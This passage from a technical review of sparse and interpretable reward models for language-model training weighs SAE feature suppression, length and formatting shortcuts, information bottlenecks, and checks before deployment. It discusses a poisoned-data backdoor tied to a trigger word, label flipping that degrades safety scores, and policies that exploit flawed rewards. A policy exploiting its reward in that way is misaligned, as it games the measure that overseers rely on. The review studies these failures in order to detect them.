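| Added verdict | 50.4% | 27.0% |
| Paraphrase | 35.4% | 34.8% |

The backdoor is clearly a concentrated shortcut, but an artificial one, because the corrupted data tied a single word to a single effect. Paraphrases show no sign of concentration, since the selected features did no better than random ones. The rewriting stopped as soon as a preference reversed, so the responses in many of these pairs probably had nearly equal scores, and almost any disturbance could restore the original preference.

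In the two Skywork models, suppressing the selected features restored 30% and 44% of the preferences that paraphrasing had reversed. The random control covered only the poisoned model, so it is unclear how much of this recovery came from choosing the right features.

Added verdicts fall in between. The researchers also trained a correction to the score that could use all 16,384 features. In Skywork-Llama, this correction restored 81.3% of the preferences that added verdicts had reversed, while suppressing 200 features restored 25.2%. In Skywork-Qwen, the figures were 95.2% and 60.5%. The effect of a verdict therefore seems to extend well beyond the 200 features that respond to it most, or correcting it seems to require raising some features while lowering others.

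### The cost in general accuracy

Suppressing the paraphrase features reduced Skywork-Qwen's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 59.6%. Its accuracy on safety questions held at about 93%, but it fell from 73.2% to 37.2% on mathematics and from 76.6% to 53.3% on factual questions. One explanation is that the same choice of words can be a superficial cue in one answer and a sign of precision in another, so suppressing a feature that responds to it removes useful information along with the shortcut.

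However, the loss of accuracy hardly depended on which features the researchers suppressed. They selected features four times for this model, using two kinds of change and two datasets, and accuracy always ended between 57.9% and 59.8%. For Skywork-Llama it fell from 87.0% to between 80.4% and 81.4%. Much of the loss may come from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which replaces the model's activations before the method suppresses any features. The SAE was trained only on HH-RLHF, which contains little mathematics. The learned correction does not change the activations, and with it Skywork-Qwen's accuracy stayed at about 83%. Testing the reconstruction with nothing suppressed would settle how much of the loss it causes.

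### Ten features for formatting

Formatting is a more natural shortcut than a backdoor, and because people like it, it counts as an unwanted driver. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 500 answers with Markdown formatting and then remove the formatting without changing the wording. In the first ten layers of six reward models, all based on Llama 3.1, they searched about 1.3 million SAE features for those that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting. Most of the best candidates were in layers 1 to 3. They then suppressed the top ten in each model and tested how often the model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one. The table averages their results over the six models.

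| Which answer has the better formatting | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Neither | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Incorrect answer | 46.2% | 53.5% |

If formatting had no influence, the three rows would be about equal. The gap between the top and bottom rows shrank from 41.9 to 29.5 points, so ten features accounted for about 30% of it. That is a lot for so few features, but most of the effect remained. The rest could come from weaker features, later layers, or other differences in style such as length. In one model, suppressing up to 50 features brought the rows closer together, and average accuracy was highest with 30 suppressed.

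Suppressing the same ten features can affect another model differently. Sun and colleagues took the features they had found in a Skywork model and suppressed them in Tulu, another of the six models. Tulu's accuracy on equally formatted answers fell from 73.8% to 63.4%, whereas suppressing its own top ten features had left it at 73.6%. This is better evidence that some features serve two purposes, because the same method did little harm to Tulu when applied to different features.

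### One direction for length

A shortcut can also be concentrated in a single direction without having an SAE feature of its own. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, compared wordy and concise versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems. The difference between their average final-layer activations, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. Removing that direction from an activation vector h leaves

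h − (p·h)p.

A linear reward head with weights w then gives the same scores as a head with weights w − (w·p)p on the original activations, so the correction is equivalent to a small change in the head.

One recent reward model from the Allen Institute for AI scored the correct answer above an incorrect one 81.2% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56.2% of the time when it was wordy. Removing p raised accuracy for wordy correct answers to 75.5% and left accuracy for concise ones almost unchanged. Four of the five models penalised wordiness, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training meant to prevent the opposite bias. Removing p lowered the five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. A similar correction almost eliminated a penalty for phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure", which had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points when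 correct answers contained them.

These results cast doubt on Sun and colleagues' conclusion that sparse features are necessary for removing such biases. They drew it after subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations, without an SAE, which reduced accuracy to between 48% and 60%. But they subtracted the same vector from every answer at several layers, whether or not the answer had any formatting. Fein and colleagues subtracted only once, and removed only as much of the direction as each answer contained.

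Whether a one-direction shortcut survives a sparsity penalty depends on the reward head's input features. The direction p can have thousands of nonzero entries, so a head trained on raw activations needs many small weights to use it, and an ℓ1 penalty may remove them. A head trained on SAE features could use the same shortcut with one weight if the dictionary has a feature for length.

Sycophancy was hard to correct this way. Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each reward model could answer correctly. The models then preferred the answer that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement reduced this, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other losses. Agreement could lie mostly in one direction and still be impossible to remove safely, because agreeing is often correct. In that case, a sparse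 reward would rightly keep it.

### Labels choose the features

In all these experiments, researchers decided in advance that a change shouldn't matter and then looked for features that responded to it. Nothing about the sparse features themselves marks them as spurious. If the researchers had compared correct answers with incorrect ones, the same ranking would have found features related to correctness, and suppressing those would have made the reward model worse.

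Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used a similar ranking to find features related to safety, a wanted driver. They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety-related pairs and an SAE with 16,384 features on each model's activations. For each feature, they compared h⁺, its total activation in chosen responses, with h⁻, its total in rejected ones:

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C).

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features and keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. A feature could score high without concerning safety, because other patterns can also distinguish chosen from rejected responses. Shi and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rate the top features for relevance to safety, and kept 32 that received the highest rating.

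They used these 32 features to rank the training pairs and reversed the labels of the top 5%. A new reward model trained on the altered data scored 71.8% on safety questions, down from 92.3%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat didn't fall. Reversing a random 5% left the safety score at 92.8%. Reversing the pairs with the largest differences in reward lowered safety to 77.7% but also cut chat accuracy from 89.4% to 57.5%. The features can also improve data, though the benefit was small. Removing the lowest-ranked 4% of pairs raised safety to 94.2%, compared with 93.0% for removing pairs at random.

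A few dozen features can therefore be enough to locate the judgments that teach a reward model about safety. This is encouraging for sparse rewards, which also need the features that should drive the reward to be few. But these reward models were trained only on safety data, so safety was probably more prominent in their activations than in those of a general-purpose model. The experiment also changed labels instead of suppressing features, so it doesn't show that the reward depends on those 32 features alone.

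### What reward models pick up from whole datasets

Experiments that begin with a suspected shortcut can't show how much of a reward model's behaviour such shortcuts explain. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, started from whole datasets instead. They trained the same small reward model on 25 subsets of PRISM and 25 of Community Alignment. Each preference pair was in 20 of its dataset's 25 subsets, so they could compare how well models judged it when they had and hadn't trained on it.

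They then annotated each response with 84 features, including its length, emotional tone and politeness, and whether it complied with the request. They added information from the datasets, such as which language model wrote the response. A small neural network used the differences between the two responses in each pair to predict how well the reward models would judge that pair. In PRISM, it explained 56% of the variance for pairs in the training data and 52% for pairs outside it. In Community Alignment, it explained 63% and 38%, respectively.

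The table shows how much each main group of features contributed to predictions for pairs outside the training data. The numbers are average absolute contributions and are best compared within a column.

| Group of features | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each response | 0.44 | (one model wrote all) |
| Length and complexity | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.25 | 0.07 |
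| Emotion | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Type of statement, such as an opinion or a question | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| How strongly people preferred the winner | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| The person's background | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Politeness | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.02 |

In PRISM, the reward models tended to judge new pairs correctly when people had preferred the longer, more complex or more compliant response. When people preferred a short answer or a refusal, the models usually had to memorise the exception. They also favoured responses from certain language models, and did badly on new pairs in which people had preferred a response from a less favoured model.

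The large figure for personal background in Community Alignment comes mainly from people with at most a secondary education. The reward models predicted these people's choices much less accurately when the training data didn't include them. Nearly all of these people joined in a second round of recruitment, so the cause could be how the researchers collected the data rather than education.

Verhoeven and colleagues stress that these are associations and that causal claims would require controlled edits to the reward models' internal representations. They regard the reward models' reliance on which language model wrote an answer as an artefact of the dataset. Some of this reliance may be justified, though, because people preferred largely the same language models that the reward models scored highly, and a stronger model's answers are often better.

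### Few and strong, or many and weak?

In the PRISM results, model identity, length and complexity, and compliance together make up about 62% of the contributions from all twelve groups that Verhoeven and colleagues measured. This does not necessarily mean that there are a few strong shortcuts, because each group is broad. The first covers 21 language models, the second nine measurements and the third 16 kinds of behaviour. About half of the variance remains unexplained. It could come from many weak features, from features nobody annotated, or from noise, since each estimate for a pair outside the training data rests on only five reward models.

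A shortcut that can be recorded as a single label can still be spread across many features inside a reward model. Model identity, for example, can be recorded as one label per response, but the reward models were not given that label and had to infer it from vocabulary, structure and tone. If each of these cues has its own feature with a small weight, a sparsity penalty could remove them all, as in the last row of the first table.

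But that calculation assumed uncorrelated features, and the features that mark one model's style tend to occur together. A sparse reward could keep the clearest one or two as proxies for the rest and still favour that model. Near-copies in the dictionary don't weaken a shortcut either, because the penalty can put all the weight on one copy. Verhoeven and colleagues found such copies when they used the method of Movva and colleagues with a different embedding model. They had difficulty reproducing the earlier features, and many of the new ones had almost identical descriptions.

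## Does a sparse reward hold up on new data and under optimisation?

A shortcut can go unnoticed as long as a reward model only judges the kind of responses it learned from. Researchers can look for trouble with three tests:

- Similar data: how often does the reward model pick the response people preferred in new pairs from the training source?
- Altered cues: how often does it do so when a shortcut no longer accompanies the better response, or accompanies the worse one?
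- Policy quality: when developers train a language model (the policy) with the reward, do its responses get better?

Two reward models built on SAEs, SARM (*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*) and *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), provide the most direct evidence about sparsity. CausalRM (Yang and colleagues) limits the amount of information the reward can use, rather than the number of features. An older study of robots, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), shows what can happen when a policy optimises an accurate reward.

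| Reward | Similar data | Altered cues | Policy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | Public benchmark only | No | No |
| SparseRM | Yes | No | Yes, but the reward only filters data |
| CausalRM | Yes | Cue made uninformative | Yes |
| Robot rewards | Yes | No | Yes |

Neither SAE study changed a cue. CARD and Crome did better than ordinary reward models when cues changed, but they don't rely on a sparse reward.

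### SARM

SARM gives the reward head SAE features instead of ordinary activations. The researchers built it in two stages:

1. They recorded activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model at the end of each sentence, using 50 million text sequences, and trained a TopK SAE on them. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the SAE has 65,536 features, and at most 192 can be active at once.
2. They attached the SAE's encoder to that layer and removed all later layers. Keeping the encoder fixed, they trained the remaining layers and a linear reward head on 80,000 preference pairs.

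SARM's codes are sparse, but nothing limits how many features have nonzero weights. The second stage also changes the layers that feed the encoder, so a feature can come to respond to different things.

The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, higher than every other model in the comparison, including GPT-4.1 (72.3) and a Skywork reward model nearly twice its size (71.8). Most of its lead over the Skywork model came from one of the benchmark's six subjects, "Ties", which uses questions with several acceptable answers. SARM did slightly worse than the Skywork model on factual questions and safety.

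No comparison in the paper removes sparsity alone. Starting with a random encoder instead of the trained one lowered the score to 68.4, so SAE training helped. But in a smaller SARM, increasing the number of active features from 48 to 240 raised the score only from 62.0 to 62.9. If sparsity were the main reason for SARM's accuracy, this fivefold change should have had a larger effect. The choice of layer mattered far more, with scores of 36.2 at layer 7 and 62.5 at layer 14. A dense reward head on the same middle layer would be a better test of sparsity's effect.

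SARM's reward is easy to edit. The researchers found the feature most associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for safe answers to safety questions rose, while other scores hardly changed.

Auditing is harder because a feature's description can omit a superficial pattern that the feature rewards. GPT-4o described one positively weighted feature as "ethical considerations", but one of the feature's three example texts was "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Another positively weighted feature, for guidance and support, also responded to friendly closing lines. A policy trained to maximise SARM's reward might therefore learn to end every answer with such a line.

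### SparseRM

SparseRM leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a small reward head:

1. The language model reads a response, and the researchers record its activations at the last token (a word, word fragment or punctuation mark) in one layer.
2. A publicly available SAE converts the activations into features. The researchers keep the 128 features that are active more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones by the widest margin, and the 128 with the widest margin the other way.
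3. They take the SAE's dictionary direction for each of these 256 features and measure how far the original activations point along it.
4. A small network turns the 256 measurements into a score. Training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's by at least a fixed margin.

Liu and colleagues trained SparseRM on about 1,000 pairs from each of three datasets. SafeRLHF and Red-Teaming concern safety, and TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions. SparseRM matched or beat most of the four fine-tuned reward models in the comparison, with less than 1% as many trained parameters. For the language model Gemma-2-9B, the table shows SparseRM's accuracy on data similar to its training data, with different inputs to the reward head.

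| Input to the reward head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse activations of SAE features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Measurements along random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Measurements along selected SAE directions (SparseRM) | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| All the original activations | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

SparseRM takes its 256 measurements from the dense activations, and nearly all of them will be nonzero, so its code isn't sparse despite the name. The sparse activations did about as well as random directions. Liu and colleagues explain that only a few of the sparse values are nonzero for any response, which leaves out useful information.

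Accuracy fell with fewer than 128 features per side, and using more than 128 improved it little or reduced it. This shows that 256 directions are enough to predict these labels, but it doesn't show that people judge by 256 features.

One of the ten strongest features for TruthfulQA was "negation or disagreement". A truthful answer to a question about a misconception often contradicts it, so a reward model could do well by giving denials higher scores. Questions whose correct answer is "yes" would reveal this shortcut, but the study didn't separate them from the rest.

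For the policy test, a language model wrote two answers to each prompt, one meant to be good and one meant to be bad. The researchers discarded pairs in which the reward model scored the bad answer higher. They then trained the language model on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs without using a score. They repeated this five times and kept the best version.

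| Filter | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 58.9% | 62.0% |
| Dense reward | 78.7% | 59.5% | 64.9% |
| SparseRM | 79.9% | 60.4% | 65.2% |

The percentages show how often the trained policy gave the better answer a higher probability. The most important comparison here is with a dense reward of about equal accuracy, and SparseRM did slightly better. But its largest lead was 1.2 points, within the margin of error for the roughly 1,000 test pairs. The lead could also come from SparseRM having far fewer inputs than the dense reward, rather than from the SAE. Training a policy with the random-direction reward would help tell these explanations apart.

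Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to features that remain stable when the responses change. They found that the cosine similarity between training responses and newly generated ones was higher in SparseRM's 256 measurements than in the full activations. This is weak evidence, because adding the same large number to every measurement would also raise cosine similarity without making the reward more reliable.

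The policy test is also weak, because the filter can only accept or reject pairs that the language model has already written, and training never directly optimises the score. A shortcut that would ruin a policy trained to maximise the score might do little harm here.

### Restricting information instead of features

An information bottleneck is another way to simplify a reward. InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024, converts a response's activations h into a short code z and tries to maximise

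I(z; preference) − λ I(h; z),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The code should reveal as much as possible about the preference judgment and as little as possible about everything else in the response.

In practice, the network produces a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each number in the code, and the reward head receives a random draw from that distribution. The penalty for each number is

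½(μ² + s² − 1 − log s²).

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and s = 1, because the draw is then pure noise, and 2.3 when μ = 2 and s = 0.5, because the draw then carries information. A distinction between responses is kept only if it improves predictions enough to justify its penalty.

Suppose one answer in each pair has a list and one is correct, and these are the same answer in half the pairs. People choose the answer with the list 90% of the time if it is also correct and 65% of the time if it isn't. If a bottleneck can encode only one yes-or-no fact about each pair, encoding which answer has the list would predict 77.5% of choices, while encoding which answer is correct would predict only 62.5%. The bottleneck therefore keeps the list and drops correctness. Even a reward model given both facts would predict only 77.5% of choices, so accuracy on similar data wouldn't reveal that correctness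 was dropped.

A bottleneck avoids one problem with sparsity penalties. In the earlier example with nine drivers and one cue, it could pass on the drivers' total as a single number, so their number would no longer be a disadvantage. But a bottleneck has no way to reject a shortcut that improves predictions.

CausalRM encodes the original activations as two codes. The reward head receives only the "causal" code, which has 128 numbers. The "non-causal" code has 512 and is meant to capture everything irrelevant to the reward. The network must be able to reconstruct the activations from both codes together. A second small predictor, the adversary, is trained to predict preferences from the non-causal code, while the rest of the network is trained to make it fail. Both codes also have an information penalty.

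This design separates features that predict preferences from features that don't, which is different from separating causes from correlates. If length helps predict people's choices, the adversary can use any trace of length in the non-causal code to predict them. Training then removes length from that code, and the reconstruction objective favours encoding it in the causal code, where it can affect the reward.

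Yang and colleagues prove that the causal features are identifiable, but the proof requires several environments in which the spurious features vary, and CausalRM's training objective doesn't compare environments.

### Testing CausalRM and InfoRM

CausalRM nevertheless did well in the tests. For the sycophancy test, Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both, so the phrase no longer predicted which response was preferred. Accuracy on data otherwise similar to the training set was as follows.

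| Reward model | Trained without the phrase | Trained and tested with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% |

The information penalty on CausalRM's reward code explains little of this result, since removing it lowered performance by only 0.5 points. Removing the penalty on the other code lowered performance by 6.7 points, and removing both lowered it by 24.6. The combination of penalties clearly matters, but the experiment doesn't show that the protection comes from compressing the reward's own input.

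A stock phrase is also a narrow example of sycophancy, and making it uninformative is an easier test than reversing its link to preference. A reward model might always favour the phrase when only one response has it, and otherwise be as accurate as the ordinary model was without the phrase. Such a model would score 62% on this test, but only 27% if the phrase appeared in 20% of preferred responses and 80% of rejected ones.

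For the length test, Yang and colleagues grouped correct answers to mathematics problems by length and compared the groups' average scores. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.14 for a version equivalent to InfoRM, and 0.12 and 0.09 for two methods designed specifically to ignore length. The researchers didn't vary the length of individual answers, so similar averages could hide opposite effects of length in different kinds of answer.

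They did edit correctness, by changing only the final answer in solutions to math problems from right to wrong and checking whether the score fell. They also trained policies directly against each reward.

| Reward model | Accuracy on similar pairs | Score fell after the edit | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 65.0% | 67.8% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 29.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 86.1% | 74.0% |

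The policy's accuracy was 66.9% before this training. InfoRM was almost as accurate as the ordinary reward model on similar pairs, but its policy was 20 points worse. That policy often ended its solutions early, without giving the final answer in the required format. In the edit test, InfoRM's score seldom fell when the final answer became wrong, so it evidently predicted the labels from other parts of the solutions, which may explain the policy's behaviour.

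InfoRM's failure may not be typical of bottlenecks. Yang and colleagues ran InfoRM themselves to compare it with their own method, though they used its recommended settings. In ordinary dialogue, an InfoRM policy lost to a CausalRM policy by a much smaller margin. With another language model as the judge, it won 17% of comparisons, lost 46% and tied the rest.

### Moving to other preference data

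Changing one cue is a controlled test, but deployment changes many things at once. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset about helpfulness or harmlessness and tested them on others about the same quality. They used a smaller reward model to label the training data, then measured how much the larger model trained on those labels improved on the smaller one.

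A Qwen model trained in the usual way on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher by 1.5 points on that data, but by only 0.5 points on another harmlessness dataset. To improve transfer, Le and colleagues penalised changes to the larger model's activations during training. This method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, although one model still scored 2.6 points lower than its teacher on a new dataset.

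The study doesn't test sparsity, and its remedy is nearly the opposite, since it preserves the pretrained model's general features instead of selecting a few that suit one dataset. We also can't tell from it how much of a drop comes from shortcuts, because annotators who follow different instructions may really want different things.

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, trained two leading reward models to prefer harmful medical or financial advice. In one of them, the angle between the activations for sound and harmful advice shrank from about 28° to 4°. The angle also shrank this way when they trained the model to prefer polite medical advice, but that version still preferred sound advice in about 90% of pairs. The shrinking angle therefore doesn't explain the preference for harm. This kind of compression is also different from a bottleneck, and the study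 doesn't show whether a sparsity or information penalty protects a reward.

A reward model's preferences can change greatly with only a small drop in its benchmark score. After training on 1,000 harmful pairs, one reward model preferred harmful advice in 88% to 98% of test pairs, up from 0%. Its RewardBench 2 score fell only from 83.8 to about 79, still well above SARM's 73.6. SARM's lead of one or two points over its rivals is therefore weak evidence of which features it uses.

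### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

Tien and colleagues studied three simulated robot tasks and generated preferences from a known true reward. They trained each reward model on more than 52,000 comparisons and then trained a policy against it.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on similar data | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
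| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Fast joint movement had a slight positive correlation with the true reward in the training data, and the policy increased it far beyond anything in that data. The learned reward scored this behaviour higher than the successful policy's behaviour, so the fault was in the reward, not in the policy's training.

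Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speed greatly improved the reaching policy, which supports using a sparse reward. Removing them didn't help with feeding, where the main error involved a relevant feature. The reward model had learned to give higher rewards for a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, because the spoon nearly always approached from the front. The policy lowered this distance further by moving the spoon behind the person's head.

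Leaving out a relevant feature was much worse. When the reward model couldn't see the food, the success rate in the feeding task dropped from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. A sparsity penalty that drops a quality feature from a reward could have the same effect.

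The itch-scratching results show how much the list of features matters. More data, a larger reward model and the removal of irrelevant features didn't solve the task. Adding one feature for "successfully scratched" improved performance greatly, even though that feature could already be computed from the reward model's inputs.

### How a policy exploits a missing feature

Suppose the quality of a response is the sum of correctness and detail. In the training data, both have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. A reward that uses only detail, with a weight of 1.8, explains 90% of the variation in quality. A developer might reasonably accept losing the other 10% for a simpler reward.

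The table shows how three changes to a response affect this reward and the true quality.

| Change in detail | Change in correctness | Change in reward | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1.6 | +3.6 | +3.6 |
| +2 | 0 | +3.6 | +2.0 |
| +4 | −5 | +7.2 | −1.0 |

The first row follows the pattern in the training data, so the reward is right on average. In the last row, the policy adds so much detail that it starts making things up. That response is worse than the original but gets the largest increase in reward. A reward with a weight of 1 on both features would match the true quality in every row.

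Choosing the best of several ordinary answers, as in Crome's evaluation, mostly produces changes like those in the first row, because the answers still come from the original language model. Training a policy can produce changes like those in the last row. A test with mild optimisation can therefore make a sparse reward look safer than it is.

Dense rewards have a different weakness. Suppose a reward correctly gives correctness and detail a weight of 1 each, but also gives 200 irrelevant features a weight of 0.1 each. Suppose too that the policy can change every feature independently, but the squares of its changes can add up to no more than t². To raise the reward most, it changes each feature in proportion to its weight. Quality then improves by

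t (q·w) / ‖w‖,

where w lists the reward's weights and q the true ones. The improvement is 1.41t for a reward with only the two correct weights. It is 1.00t for the dense reward, because the policy spends half of its t² on irrelevant features. A reward that uses only detail also achieves 1.00t, so the two errors are equally costly here. With 400 irrelevant features, the dense reward achieves only 0.82t and the sparse one is better.

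Sparsity helps under optimisation when it removes many small errors without removing an important quality. It also makes a missing quality easier to notice. A developer can read a list of 20 features, see that correctness is missing, and add it or change a weight. This is much harder with thousands of unnamed activations. Checking the list does depend on accurate feature names.

### Checks before using a sparse reward

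A developer can begin by editing each selected feature in real responses and asking people to choose between the versions. With 100 judgments per feature, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Having fewer features makes this check much more practical, since a reward with 32 features would need 3,200 judgments and one with 256 would need 25,600.

The same edits can test the size of each weight. If 60% of people choose the version with more of a wanted driver, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that its score should be about log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. If its score is 1.5 higher, the reward gives the driver too much weight, and a policy trained on that reward would probably overuse the driver.

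The developer can also refit the reward separately for different groups of annotators. The selected features will vary somewhat by chance, so the developer should also refit it on random groups of the same size. If the real groups differ more than the random ones, the annotators may have different preferences or may have judged different kinds of responses. Comparing the rewards' scores on the same edited pairs is safer than comparing lists of features, because two near-copies of a feature can replace each other without changing the scores. A feature selected for every group could still reflect a taste the groups share, such as a liking for lists.

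Finally, the developer should compare the sparse reward with a dense one that uses the same layer of the same language model and is equally accurate on similar data. A third reward with random directions would show whether having fewer inputs is enough. All three should judge pairs from three conditions, with the suspected shortcut in the better response, the worse response, or neither. With 1,000 pairs in each condition, the margin of error is about three percentage points.

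The developer can then train a policy directly against each reward, letting each move equally far from the original language model. People should judge the responses at several points during training, though an automatic check can replace them where correct answers exist. If a policy's reward score keeps rising after the quality of its responses stops improving, comparing its latest responses with earlier ones should show which features it is exploiting.
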